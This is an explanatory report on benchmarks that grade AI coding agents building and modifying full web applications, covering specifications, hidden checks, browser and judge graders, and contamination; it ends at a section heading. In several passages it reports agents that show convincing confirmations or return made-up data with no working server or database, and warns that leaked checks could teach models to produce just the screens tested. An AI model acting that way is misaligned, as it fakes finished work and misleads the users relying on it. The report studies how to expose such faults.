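# Benchmarking AI coding agents on full web-application builds: scoring creation and modification across many quality dimensions

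## What is being measured when an AI builds a whole web application

A web application is a program that people use through a browser, such as an online shop, a booking system or a company's expense tracker. Building one used to take a programmer, and often several. Coding agents can now do it from a request in ordinary language. These are AI models that write, run and edit code over many steps, using tools such as a terminal and a browser. Companies such as Replit and Lovable sell this ability to people who have never programmed. Building software this way is called vibe coding. Web applications made up about 96% of the vibe-coded software surveyed in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026). Of 8,695 such web applications, 984 were in live use.

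A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the results, used to compare systems. For whole web applications, grading is the difficult part because an agent can correctly build the layer users see while the layers beneath it are missing.

### What lies behind the screen

In an invented example, a clinic wants an appointment-booking application. Patients sign up, choose a doctor and a free slot, pay a deposit by card and receive an email reminder the day before. Receptionists see every doctor's calendar and can move or cancel any appointment. Doctors see only their own appointments. The clinic gives the same request to two competing products, platform A and platform B, and wants to know which did the better job.

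The patient sees the front end, which runs in their browser and includes the calendar, the form and the "Book" button. Pressing the button should send a message to the back end, the code on the server that checks that the slot is still free, reserves it and replies. If the agent never wrote the back end, the button can still turn green and display a confirmation, but the clinic won't receive the booking.

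The database holds the clinic's patients, slots and payments. An agent can skip it and keep the bookings in the page's temporary memory, so the application seems to work until someone reloads the page and the bookings disappear. AfterQuery's *App-Bench* compared ten tools as they stood in December 2025, with two developers testing every generated application by hand. One commercial platform consistently failed to store user accounts in a database, although the request required this.

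Login and roles determine what each user can see and do. A mistake could show one patient's appointments to another, or lock a doctor out. AfterQuery set a hospital task similar to the clinic task, and several of the resulting applications offered no choice of role at sign-up, so they treated every user the same. Some applications had separate screens for each role but never recorded anyone's role in the database, so every login defaulted to guest. One application kept switching between two home pages every half second.

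The application may also depend on outside services, such as Stripe for card payments and an email provider for the reminders. These can fail without the user noticing. For example, the form may accept a card number and show a thank-you message without charging the card. Agents also do much worse on applications that need these services. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on fifty applications. The leading model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 71% of tests on applications without payments or email and 30% on applications that needed both. Only seven applications needed both, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the average over all models also fell, from 34% to 13%.

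The same researchers found that, in applications that started, 46.7% of failures were missing features and 20.4% were problems with sign-up, login or roles. In another 14.8%, the application blocked a user from doing something legitimate, most often because the database's access rules were misconfigured. Display and navigation faults made up 6.0%. Some missing features are easy to see, so these categories don't cleanly separate visible from invisible faults, but a reviewer who judged only by appearance would miss many failures. Saxena, Trivedi and Jyothi (2026) report the same pattern across six app-building platforms in *SWE-WebDevBench*, with polished interfaces that "mask absent or broken backend infrastructure". Their sample was small, with three kinds of application on each platform.

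### Model, harness and platform

A ranking may compare models, models in particular harnesses, or app-building platforms, and headlines often don't make clear which. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, instructions and limits. An app-building platform is a product that combines a model, a harness, hosting and a database, so that a user can request an application and get one that is already running.

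The harness gets little attention, but it can substantially change a model's score. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected results for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for an agent working at a command line. The model solved 58.0% of the tasks in one harness and 79.8% in another, a difference as large as that between some generations of models.

A benchmark can test a model with almost no harness by giving it the request and grading the code it returns. *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) mostly does this, with twelve models and two agents among its fourteen entrants. To compare models as agents, a benchmark has to run them all in the same harness, which may suit some models better than others. Vibe Code Bench runs every model in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and Tran and colleagues list this among the study's limitations because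 a model might score higher in a different harness. A third approach is to rank pairs of models and harnesses. In 2025, *WebGen-Bench* tried several models in each of three harnesses, and the combination of DeepSeek-R1 and Bolt.diy got the top score of 27.8%.

App-Bench ranks finished products and compares platforms with coding assistants that programmers run themselves. The assistants started from a prepared project template, while the platforms had no template but could each use their own hosting. This comparison is reasonable for a buyer, who gets the whole bundle, but it doesn't show which part of the bundle accounts for the score.

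So the right kind of ranking depends on the decision. Replit uses the benchmark presented in *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) to choose which models to run on its platform. The clinic needs to know about A and B as sold, so a ranking of models in OpenHands is of no use to it unless it plans to hire someone to run OpenHands.

### From single functions to whole applications

The first widely used tests of AI coding were much smaller. HumanEval consists of 164 Python exercises, each calling for a single function. *Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score on it had reached 99.4% by mid-2024. A test no longer separates strong systems when they all score close to full marks. In October 2023, a Princeton group introduced SWE-bench, which uses 2,294 reported issues from twelve real Python repositories. For each issue, the system must find the relevant files and write a fix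 that passes the project's hidden tests. At first no system fixed more than about 2% of the issues. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) attributes the first big jump, which brought the score to 12.5%, to a better harness around the same model.

SWE-bench still begins with software that people designed. The investment firm Georgian says in *Vibe Check* that it helped build one of the newer benchmarks because existing tests covered the narrower problem of fixing a bug in an existing codebase. Krishnan (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, argues from the users' side that fewer than one person in 200 can program, whereas nearly everyone can describe an application they want.

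Krishnan also explains why unit tests, the old way of grading, did not carry over. A unit test calls a piece of code by name and compares the result with the expected one, so whoever writes the test has to know the name in advance. When an agent designs an application from nothing, nobody can know the names beforehand. The request could prescribe them all, but no real user writes requests like that. Krishnan's team tried generating tests from the finished code, then settled on having an AI agent click through the application.

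Models with similar scores on SWE-bench can differ widely when they build whole applications. In March 2026 Tran and colleagues reported that MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.8 percentage points apart on SWE-bench but 42.7 points apart on whole applications, where they scored 14.9% and 57.6%. MiniMax M2.5 ran without usable vision in its browser, so it could not look at its own pages as Claude Opus 4.6 could. This probably explains only part of the gap, because when the researchers switched off vision for three models, two scored lower, but those models still beat the open-weight ones (models whose parameters anyone can download). Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on other applications in *ViBench*, where open-weight models that were competitive on SWE-bench failed completely on up to 40% of whole-application tasks.

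However, this was the gap in early 2026, and it may not hold at other times. On the 3 December 2026 leaderboard of Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), a later MiniMax model is about seven points behind the leader.

### Creation tasks and modification tasks

In a creation task, such as the clinic's original request, the agent starts from an empty workspace and builds a complete application. In a modification task, it changes an existing application. For example, a month later the clinic might ask that patients be able to move their own appointments, up to a day in advance. The request is short, but it affects the calendar, the deposits and the reminders, which all have to keep working.

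Benchmarks divide modification work in different ways. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) separates sixteen kinds of edit, such as adding a shopping cart, from eleven kinds of repair, for which an AI model planted defects in sound pages. *VibeSWEBench* (Islam, Ali and colleagues) also separates new features from bug repair. Web-Bench consists of 50 projects, each a chain of 20 tasks in which later tasks depend on earlier ones. An agent that fails a task and its retry goes no further in that project. ViBench 2.0 builds up 17 products through 241 feature requests and grades only the finished products, which is close to how a customer would judge them but cannot show which request caused a problem.

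Scores for modifying an application also depend on whose code the agent starts from. Zhong and colleagues found that adding a feature to a stable reference application was easier than building one from nothing, yet seven of nine models did worse when they had to extend their own earlier work. Giving every agent the same starting application isolates skill at making changes. When each agent continues from its own artifact (the application that one run produced), the score also reflects the quality of the first build. The clinic would be in this second situation if it stayed with platform A or B.

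### One evaluation from request to score

Vibe Code Bench has a published procedure, and with the clinic's application in place of one of its real tasks it would run like this:

1. The benchmark's authors prepare a specification, which is the written request for the agent, and a set of checks. A check is any single test of an artifact that ends in pass or fail. Here each check is a workflow, made of several user actions in order: sign up, book a slot, pay, cancel. One action or expected outcome within a workflow is a substep.
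2. The agent receives the specification and builds the application in an isolated environment with a terminal, a browser, a database and test versions of the payment and email services. It has five hours at most.
3. The evaluation software starts the artifact. If the application never becomes reachable, every workflow fails.
4. A browser evaluator, which is an AI agent that tests an artifact by clicking through it as a user would, carries out each workflow in a fresh browser session and marks each substep as passed or failed.
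5. A judge model, an AI model that grades recorded evidence or code against written criteria, reviews each failure against the screenshots and the log of actions. The failure counts only if the evidence supports it. Vals AI added this step in November 2026 to remove failures that were the evaluator's own fault.
6. The results are added up. A workflow passes if enough of its substeps succeeded, the application's score is the share of its workflows that passed, and the benchmark score is the average over all applications.

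Suppose the clinic's application has twelve workflows, and that platform A's version passes nine of them (75%) while platform B's passes six (50%). If A's three failures all involve card payments, the clinic cannot open for bookings with either version.

The choice of what to count in the last step can greatly change the reported result. ViBench 2.0 counts a build as a success only if it passes every one of its test plans. Catasta reports that the three strongest models passed up to 98% of test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Both figures can be true because each product has many test plans. There are 544 for 17 products, an average of 32 each, and if failures occurred at random, a 98% pass rate would leave 0.98³², or about 52%, of builds without a fault.

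### The main benchmarks

Six benchmarks cover most of this ground.

| Benchmark | Maker | Task type | Grading method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe Code Bench | Tran and colleagues, Vals AI and MIT | Creation | Browser evaluator follows written workflows |
| ViBench | Zhong and colleagues, Replit, Georgian and Carnegie Mellon | Creation and modification | Automated evaluator operates a browser |
| SWE-WebDevBench | Saxena and colleagues, developers of an app-building platform | Creation and modification | 68 metrics, 25 of them primary |
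| WebCoderBench | Liu and colleagues, Peking University and partners | Creation | Fixed rules and judge models, applied to code and screenshots |
| WebCompass | Lei and colleagues, Nanjing University and Kuaishou | Creation and modification | Browser evaluator for creation; judge model with a checklist for modification |
| Web-Bench | Xu and colleagues, ByteDance | Chains of 20 dependent tasks | Scripted browser tests |

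Benchmarks differ mainly in whether they grade an application by reading its code and first screens or by using it in a live browser. The first method, which WebCoderBench uses, takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but *WebCraftBench* (2026) points out that it may give credit for functions that no user can reach once the application is running. Testing in a live browser catches those cases, but it covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and a failed check may be the evaluator's mistake. Lei and colleagues use a live browser for creation, where the result is open-ended, and consider the changed code and before-and-after screenshots sufficient for edits and repairs. This shortcut is reasonable for small front-end changes but would be risky for the clinic's rescheduling feature, which depends on what happens in the database.

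It also matters who made each benchmark, because some of these companies sell what they measure. QwikBuild, for example, advertises its first place on SWE-WebDevBench. On Vibe Code Bench, the best model passed about 62% of workflows in March 2026 and about 84% in December 2026, under a stricter rule for what counts as a pass.

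## Writing the specifications and the hidden checks

The agent sees the specification but not the checks that determine its score, so the two must agree. Benchmark designers first choose the applications, then write a specification for each, derive checks from it, audit the checks against it, freeze both, and keep some tasks unpublished. Most importantly, every check must follow from the specification. Otherwise, an agent can meet every stated requirement and still fail.

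### Choosing the applications

Benchmark authors can invent applications, start from ones people have already built, collect requests people typed, or pick existing products to copy, but each source leaves something out.

Tran and colleagues invented the tasks in Vibe Code Bench, taking ideas from consumer applications, start-up pitches, consulting case studies and common office needs. Of the 100 specifications, 24 describe personal tools such as a habit tracker, 45 describe products that a lone founder might launch, and 31 describe internal business tools such as procurement approval. Inventing tasks let the researchers control this mix, but the proportions are their guess at what people want. The mix affects the results because scores differ between categories. On the test half of the benchmark, sixteen models averaged 43.0% on personal tools and 18.6% on internal business tools.

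ViBench is closer to real demand because Zhong and colleagues derived its tasks from records of real use on Replit, initially covering 15 applications. Georgian says the team wrote new requirement documents inspired by anonymized versions of what users had built. This limits the sample to Replit's customers, and probably to ideas that Replit's agent could handle, since a user whose project failed early may have left no application to draw on.

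For WebCoderBench, Liu and colleagues sampled 5,000 requests from one week of traffic on a company's online AI service and kept 1,572. Three experts reviewed each request and removed those that were incomprehensible, lacked their attachments or did not suit plain HTML pages. The HTML filter probably removed many requests for applications that need a server and a database. More than half of the remaining requests are for entertainment (435) or small utilities (404), and only 14 concern health care. Because a user's later messages respond to what a particular model had just produced, the researchers also merged conversations into single requests, which are therefore only partly in the users' own words.

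An existing product can also take the place of a written specification. *SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent explore a running application through the screen, as a person would, and then rebuild it. The benchmark covers 28 websites and 26 Android applications, with 1,446 hidden requirements. One annotator used each product and took 20 to 40 screenshots, GPT-6 Astra drafted a checklist of requirements from these, and a second annotator compared the draft with the live product. Five agent systems attempted 42 of the applications, and the best fully reproduced 22.9% of the requirements.

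That score combines two skills, finding out what a product does and building it. It also depends heavily on what the annotators chose to list. For example, 26 of the 36 requirements for the project-management tool Trello concern automation, the kind of function agents reproduced worst. The researchers excluded payments, real-time data and features involving several users, because a single machine can't reproduce them faithfully. The clinic's application consists largely of the kinds of features they excluded.

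The published task most similar to the clinic's application is in *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of twelve tasks. Each task has a detailed written specification for a copy of a named business product, and one of the products is the scheduling tool Calendly. Eight models built the Calendly copy three times each. In 16 of the 24 builds, two people could book the same slot, and in 18, the application offered a slot during the hour that is skipped when the clocks go forward. However, naming the product lets an agent fill gaps in the specification from what it remembers of Calendly, which it couldn't do for a particular clinic's rules.

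Records of real use are the best starting point for a benchmark meant to guide buyers, if its developers add tasks for needs the records miss and publish the resulting mix.

### Deciding how hard the tasks should be

Outside services are one way to control difficulty. In Vibe Code Bench, 28 of the 100 applications need email, payments or both. Tran and colleagues included them because real products need them and because they add problems that simple record-keeping applications lack, such as keeping a payment and a database entry consistent. For the 50 test applications, the drop in scores mentioned earlier breaks down by service as follows:

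| Services needed | Applications | Average score over 16 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 34.18% |
| Email only | 4 | 23.20% |
| Payments only | 2 | 10.55% |
| Email and payments | 7 | 13.49% |

Payments seem to cause most of the drop in scores, although the few applications that take them may also be harder in other ways. A cleaner test would use two versions of the same specification, such as the clinic's application with and without deposits. The difference between their scores would then be mostly due to the payments.

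Authors also often sort tasks into difficulty tiers. Tran and colleagues did this after testing, ranking the test applications by how well the sixteen models had done on them. The average score was 44.3% on the 23 easy applications, 21.4% on the 19 medium ones and 6.0% on the eight hard ones. Because the tiers were based on these scores, the decline does not show what makes an application hard. The tiers are more useful for comparing models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.9% on the hard applications, compared with 13.1% for GPT-5.3-Codex, which led overall, although eight applications are too few to establish which model is better on hard ones.

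Labels assigned in advance avoid the circularity. Liu and colleagues had people, helped by a model, sort requests into five levels of complexity, with 179 requests labelled very simple and 43 very complex. Chauhan and colleagues built one deliberately difficult capability into each task. In the Calendly task, the app had to offer correct slots across time zones without double bookings. The Calendly builds passed 84% of the tests of basic functions and 33% of the scheduling tests. This gap is somewhat inflated because the researchers compared the group of tests with the best results to the group with the worst.

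Benchmarks also become easier as models improve. According to Georgian, the best model in the original study passed 45.7% of ViBench's tasks, and by May 2026 a newer model passed 87.8% of the creation tasks in an enlarged set of 24 applications.

### Writing the specification

In Vibe Code Bench, an AI model expanded each idea into a short draft. Product managers and software engineers edited the drafts, and two senior project managers then reviewed them all again for missing information and ambiguity. Vals AI keeps each specification under one page. Krishnan says the specifications are meant to be longer than a typical vibe-coding prompt but much shorter than a professional requirements document. He considers a specification complete if independent developers, working from it alone, could build an application that passes every test.

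Longer specifications make that standard easier to meet. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) has 186 tasks in which an agent writes a complete code project from scratch. Most are libraries and developer tools, and the median specification is about 16,900 characters, or several pages. That much detail makes it fair to test many exact behaviours. But people who can't program don't write such documents, and they also need an agent to make sensible decisions about everything they left out.

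A short specification leaves those decisions to the agent, so its checks have to accept any reasonable choice. It can still leave out requirements that everyone would expect. One request in WebCoderBench is for a minimalist Pomodoro timer, a clock for timed work sessions, that plays a sound when it finishes. The checklist also includes setting, starting, pausing and resetting the timer. None of these is in the request, but a timer without them would be useless. Checks can legitimately rely on conventions like these if they do so sparingly.

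Benchmark authors must also decide whether to require particular technologies. Vibe Code Bench's specifications don't name any, but its general instructions to every agent require React, a common toolkit for front ends, and Supabase, which provides the database and login. Tran and colleagues found that without this rule the applications varied too much to test consistently at scale. With the rule, however, the scores may not carry over to other technologies. ViBench sets no technical constraints.

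SWE-Marathon-Ext specifies how the application starts and the exact form of the requests its back end must accept, but leaves the internal design to the agent. Test programs can therefore send requests directly, including two bookings for the same slot at the same moment. The clinic can't impose these requirements on platforms A and B, which provide their own hosting and databases, so it has to write a one-page request and test what appears on the screen.

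### Turning a sentence into a workflow

Vibe Code Bench has 964 workflows with 10,131 substeps in total, an average of about ten workflows per application and ten substeps per workflow. AI drafted the workflows too, and the same reviewers corrected them.

One published example is Zeeter, a small social network. Its specification limits posts to 280 characters. The matching workflow tries to publish a 281-character post, which the application should block, and then a 280-character post, which it should accept. Testing both sides of the limit catches an application with no limit as well as one whose limit is slightly wrong.

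Suppose that the clinic's invented specification contains this sentence: "Once a patient has paid the deposit for a slot, no other patient can book it." The workflow could be:

1. Sign up as a patient with the first test email address.
2. Open Dr Osei's free slots for next Tuesday.
3. Choose 10:00 and continue to payment.
4. Pay the deposit with the test card.
5. Verify that the patient's appointments include Tuesday at 10:00.
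6. Sign out.
7. Sign up as another patient with the second test email address.
8. Open Dr Osei's slots for next Tuesday.
9. Verify that this patient cannot book 10:00.
10. Verify that this patient can still select 10:30.

Without the last substep, an application that showed the second patient no slots at all would pass. Substep 9 leaves the design open, so the application may hide the slot, mark it as taken or refuse the booking.

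Writing the workflow also exposes gaps in the specification. Patients can't book Dr Osei unless the app includes that doctor, so the specification must list the doctors and their hours. It must also mention that patients can see their own appointments. Vals AI fixed similar gaps in February 2026 by clarifying how login should work and adding detail on some features that the workflows tested.

Each workflow should create its own accounts and data so that one test can't affect the next, but the results still won't be independent. All ten of Zeeter's workflows begin with a sign-up, so a broken sign-up form would fail them all. In the clinic's case, a payment fault would fail the workflow above even if the application handled double bookings perfectly. A second version could avoid this by having a receptionist make the first booking without a deposit, if the specification allows that. Because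 the two patients act one after the other, the workflow also can't detect the fault that appears when both press the button at once.

### Auditing the checks against the specification

Unfair checks are common even in benchmarks that experts have reviewed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 bug-fixing tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, although three experts had already approved every task in the benchmark. The audit covered only tasks the model had struggled with, so the rate for all 500 is lower, but the faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark.

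In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and allowed only one particular implementation. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered functions that the description left out.

An unfair check for the clinic might be a substep after payment: "Verify that the patient receives a confirmation email." The invented specification requires only a reminder the day before the appointment. If platform A sends no confirmation, it fails the workflow despite building what the clinic requested. If the clinic wants the email, the authors can add a sentence to the specification and have both platforms build again. If not, they can delete the substep, since substep 5 already confirms the booking in a way that the specification supports.

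Whether a borderline check is fair depends on what else the agent received. One Zeeter workflow requires a success message after a user saves profile changes, which the specification doesn't mention. The check is defensible in Vibe Code Bench because its general instructions tell every agent to give users feedback on all operations. It would be unfair to platforms A and B if they received only the Zeeter specification. The workflow has only six substeps, so failing one would fail the whole workflow, even under the benchmark's earlier bar of 90%.

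The problem grows with the size of the task. The median E2E-SWE task has 38 hidden tests, and an agent must pass all of them. If each test had an independent 1% chance of being unfair, about 32% of tasks with 38 tests would contain at least one unfair test (1 − 0.99³⁸).

Ding and colleagues use AI agents to find these faults. A software engineer works with a model to write the hidden tests, and then a specification that covers them. Two agents then review the tests. One compares them with the original project, without seeing the specification, and looks for trivial tests and missing functions. The other compares them with the specification, without seeing the original project, so it can't use knowledge missing from the specification. Next, coding agents attempt the task, and another reviewer decides whether the code or the task is at fault for each failed test. A repair agent then corrects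 the specification or the tests, and the cycle repeats.

After these repairs, the researchers examined 744 attempts by four models. A judge model attributed at least one failure to the task itself in 29 attempts (3.9%), and ignoring those failures would have turned 16 attempts (2.2%) into successes. These rates are low for such large tasks, but the judge was Claude Opus 5, one of the four models being tested. There is also no matching figure from before the repairs to show how much the procedure helped. Reviewing failures also can't reveal a test that is too easy, because broken code passes it.

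Chauhan and colleagues use a different safeguard. Experts build a reference solution for each task, and it must score 100% in three separate grading runs before the task enters the benchmark. This shows that the task is possible and the grading is reasonably stable. It doesn't rule out tests that are too narrow, since the reference solution will pass any test modelled on it, so the methods work best together. For a small benchmark like the clinic's, someone who had no part in writing the specification could do much of the checking by marking the sentence in it that supports each substep.

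### Freezing the tasks and holding some back

After the audit, the authors freeze the specifications and checks under a version number. Later corrections are still likely, and the work they require depends on whether the specifications or only the checks change. When Vals AI revised its specifications in February 2026, it reran every model from scratch because the agents would be reading a different request. In November it changed only the checks and the grading, so it could re-grade the applications the models had already built.

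The last step is to decide what to publish. Vibe Code Bench has two halves of similar composition:

| | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 50 | 50 |
| Workflows | 491 | 473 |
| Substeps | 4,995 | 5,136 |
| Internal business tools | 15 | 16 |
| Applications needing email or payments | 15 | 13 |

The published scores come from the test half, which stays private. Tran and colleagues call the validation half public, but the benchmark's web page is labeled "Proprietary", and in December 2026 an access plan was still only promised there. For most of its benchmarks, Vals AI offers an open validation set and licenses a private one to companies. Anyone planning to use the 50 validation tasks should ask about access first.

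Secrecy guards against contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others about SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from public code. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description.

Contamination also makes unfair checks more harmful. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release history. A model without that recall could have written an equally good fix and failed.

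Ding and colleagues tried to measure how much code models copy from memory. They cut off internet access, split each program into overlapping runs of twelve tokens (the names and symbols that make up code), and calculated

containment = |G ∩ R| / |G|

where G is the collection of runs in the agent's code and R is the collection in the original project. Three Claude models exceeded 50% on between 24 and 30 of the 186 tasks, while eight of the thirteen models never did. Yet the three models' success rates on those tasks differed from their rates on the rest by only −0.6, +5.3 and +9.6 percentage points. Remembering much of the original code was therefore no guarantee of passing.

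An invented application such as the clinic's has no original code to memorize, so the main danger is that the checks leak. A model trained on them could learn to add the messages and screens the checks test for. OpenAI recommends putting published tasks behind a password and marking them with canary strings, unique text that lets developers filter the tasks out of training data. Agent transcripts need the same protection, because they normally include the request.

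Even a private task is not completely secret. Each run sends the specification to the company whose model or platform is being tested, and a browser evaluator that runs on a commercial model sends the checks to that model's supplier. Vibe Code Bench originally used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its evaluator, so its checks went to Anthropic, whose models were also in the ranking. Benchmark authors can keep the checks private by running an open-weight evaluator on their own machines, if they can find one that grades accurately enough.

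## Checking whether a newly created application works

Once the checks are frozen, a grader has to apply them to applications that may look nothing alike. Platform A might show the clinic's free slots in a monthly calendar and platform B in a drop-down list, and the same check has to work on both. The grader can pass something that is broken (a false pass) or fail something that works (a false failure).

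### From starting the application to a verdict

Vibe Code Bench requires every agent to submit a configuration file for Docker Compose, a tool that starts all the parts of an application with one command. The evaluation software runs that command and waits for the application to become reachable, for up to three minutes in Tran and colleagues' setup. An application that doesn't become reachable in time fails every workflow. This is harsh when the only fault is one wrong setting, but a user couldn't use that application either. Among the five lowest-scoring models, 14.0% of applications failed to start. All applications from the five highest-scoring models started, but 12.8% of them passed no workflows.

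Each workflow gets a fresh browser session, so no login or saved data carries over from the previous one. The browser evaluator looks at the page, chooses an action such as a click, carries it out and looks again. One substep can take several actions. To sign up as a patient, for example, the evaluator may have to find the right link, fill in four fields and press a button. Meanwhile the software saves screenshots, copies of the page's structure and a log of the actions. At the end, the evaluator returns its verdicts.

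Tran and colleagues allowed the evaluator 100 actions per workflow and two hours per application. They counted a workflow as failed if the evaluator crashed or ran out of time before returning its verdicts. This is fair when the application hangs, but it also penalizes applications that were working normally when the evaluator crashed. It would be fairer to repeat the workflow after a crash, count a failure only if the application caused the problem, and publish the number of workflows that never received a verdict.

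The limit on how many actions the evaluator can take also affects its accuracy. *WebUIProof* (2026) tested limits of 5, 10 and 15 actions on the same 100 samples. With higher limits, the evaluator timed out less often and agreed more often with human graders. Other disagreements arose because the evaluator couldn't find the right element on the page, or because the page didn't respond to its action as expected.

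Ordinary page elements can cause this kind of trouble. In February 2026, Vals AI gave its evaluator new tools for handling date pickers and made it better at waiting for slow actions. Without such tools, an evaluator might fail the clinic's application because it couldn't select next Tuesday.

An evaluator is more likely to make a mistake when a check requires a lot of preparation. If it has to create six appointments before it can check the receptionist's calendar, one mistake can make the check fail. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by listing the necessary starting data in the request, so the agent builds an application that already contains it.

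### Four kinds of grader

Benchmarks use scripts, browser evaluators, judge models and people as graders, and each has different blind spots.

| Grader | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted test | Named elements on a page, or a server's exact replies | Working functions that the script's author did not foresee |
| Browser evaluator | What a user sees after each action | Faults with no visible effect during the test |
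| Judge model reading code or screenshots | Code that no workflow reaches, and the look of a page | Whether the code works when it runs |
| Human tester | What a user sees, including anything confusing | Faults with no visible effect, and functions the tester gives up looking for |

A scripted test gives the browser fixed instructions, such as clicking the element called `book-button` and checking that the word "Confirmed" appears. It is fast, cheap and repeatable but, like a unit test, it depends on names that the coding agent is free to choose.

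Slack's *Agentic Testing* compared AI-written scripts with a browser agent on two workflows in Slack's messaging product, a reply to a message and a longer search. The scripts, which a model had written from a description, failed in about 8% of runs on the reply and 48% on the search. The agent failed in none of the runs on the reply and about 12% on the search. The product was presumably working, so most of these failures were probably false. Only about a fifth of the agent's runs followed exactly the same sequence of actions, so it often reached the goal by a route that a fixed script would not have allowed.

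The agent took five to eight minutes, whereas a finished script ran in under a minute. The agent was also more expensive, typically costing $15 to $30 per run. Its failure rate rose to between 12% and 20% when it controlled the browser by issuing separate commands through a terminal, mainly because of login and timing problems. Engineers who know a page well would write better scripts than these, but a benchmark that grades hundreds of new applications can't have someone study each one first.

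Scripts work better when the specification defines the exact interface, as it does in SWE-Marathon-Ext. *BackendForge* (2026) relies entirely on such specifications. The agent builds only a back end in each of its 56 tasks, and none of its 7,890 tests uses a web page.

Even a script that inspects only the end result can be too narrow. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) audited the scripts in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a desktop computer. The audit found no false passes, but two annotators identified 37 and 35 false failures and agreed on 34 of them. In one case, the agent added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the script checked only column C.

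A judge model that reads code or screenshots doesn't have to navigate the page, but it has to infer how the application would behave. *WebDevJudge* (2025) tested judge models that read code and agents that navigated the live site, and concluded that neither could yet replace human evaluation. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a judge that only reads code still cannot observe what happens when a patient presses "Book". One solution is to combine the methods. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model, describes an evaluation in which the judge reads the source code, clicks through the live page and inspects the terminal output before it decides. Such a judge could notice that a confirmation message appears even when the booking fails.

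Human graders are the usual standard for judging other graders, but they make mistakes too. Krishnan says Vals AI's browser evaluator often kept trying longer than the human testers, and sometimes found that a function worked after a person had given up and marked it as broken.

All four graders also depend on someone deciding what to test. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left this to the agents. It used 100 applications built with Lovable. Human annotators listed what should work in each one and recorded the defects. Ten models then wrote their own checklists and looked for the defects by using the applications. GPT-5.1 did best overall, but it found only a third of the defects, and only about a quarter of the defects it reported were real. Some defects were missed because the checklists covered only about 63% of the items on the human lists, and others were missed during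 testing. Carefully written workflows remove the first problem, so an evaluator that follows them should miss less than these results suggest.

### Exposing a missing server or database

A false confirmation can mislead a browser evaluator as easily as a patient. *FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated website that displayed a false confirmation despite having no server or database. An application like this would pass the clinic's workflow if the final step were "Verify that a confirmation appears".

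The clinic can expose the fault by looking for the booking again under different conditions:

| Check after booking | What it exposes | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reload the page | Bookings held only in the page's temporary memory | Bookings saved in the patient's own browser |
| Sign in as a receptionist in a second browser | Bookings saved only in the patient's browser | Bookings held in the server's temporary memory |
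| Restart the server and look again | Bookings held only in the server's temporary memory | Bookings saved with wrong details that no page displays |
| Inspect the database | Missing or wrong records | Faults in how the application later uses the records |

The second browser is important because an application that saved all its accounts and posts in one browser could otherwise pass, although two people on different computers would never see each other's posts. Several of Vibe Code Bench's published workflows sign out of one account and into another, for example to verify that a Zeeter member is notified of a new follower. But the Zeeter specification requires every main workflow to work within one browser session. The benchmark's general instructions forbid stand-ins for the database, but these workflows alone would not detect one.

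Lu and colleagues built a benchmark, FullStack-Bench, that looks behind the page directly. It uses the 101 website requests from WebGen-Bench with three sets of tests:

- In 647 front-end tests, a browser evaluator carries out a task while the software records what the application writes to its database. The result counts only if those records match what the task should have produced.
- In 604 back-end tests, a judge agent finds out which requests the server accepts, sends some and examines the replies. The main score again requires suitable database activity.
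- In 389 database tests, a judge model receives the column names and first five rows of every table, and decides whether the database holds the kind of data the application needs.

The researchers ran several agent systems with the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and explicitly asked each one for a back end. The scores for four of them, in percent, were:

| Agent system | Front end, page only | Front end, with database activity | Back end, replies only | Back end, with database activity | Database |
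|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGen-Agent | 61.4 | 56.0 | 67.2 | 39.6 | 62.0 |
| OpenHands | 45.1 | 40.4 | 64.9 | 35.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen-Code | 39.9 | 36.2 | 59.3 | 25.8 | 68.4 |
| FullStack-Dev | 67.8 | 64.7 | 83.4 | 77.8 | 77.9 |

Requiring database activity lowered the back-end score by 28 to 34 percentage points for the three systems other than FullStack-Dev, the researchers' own. Lu and colleagues explain that these three often used made-up data in place of a real back end, so a server could give convincing replies without storing anything. Their front-end scores fell by only three to five points, probably because many of those tests need little database activity.

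The database test is the weakest of the three as evidence that an application works. A table with the right columns and five sample rows can pass it even if the booking form is not connected to that table. The clinic would learn more by making a booking and then looking for that record in the database. If a platform doesn't let its customers open the database, the receptionist's view in a second browser is the best substitute. The clinic can check for deposits in Stripe's test account and for reminders in the inbox.

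### How closely evaluators agree with people

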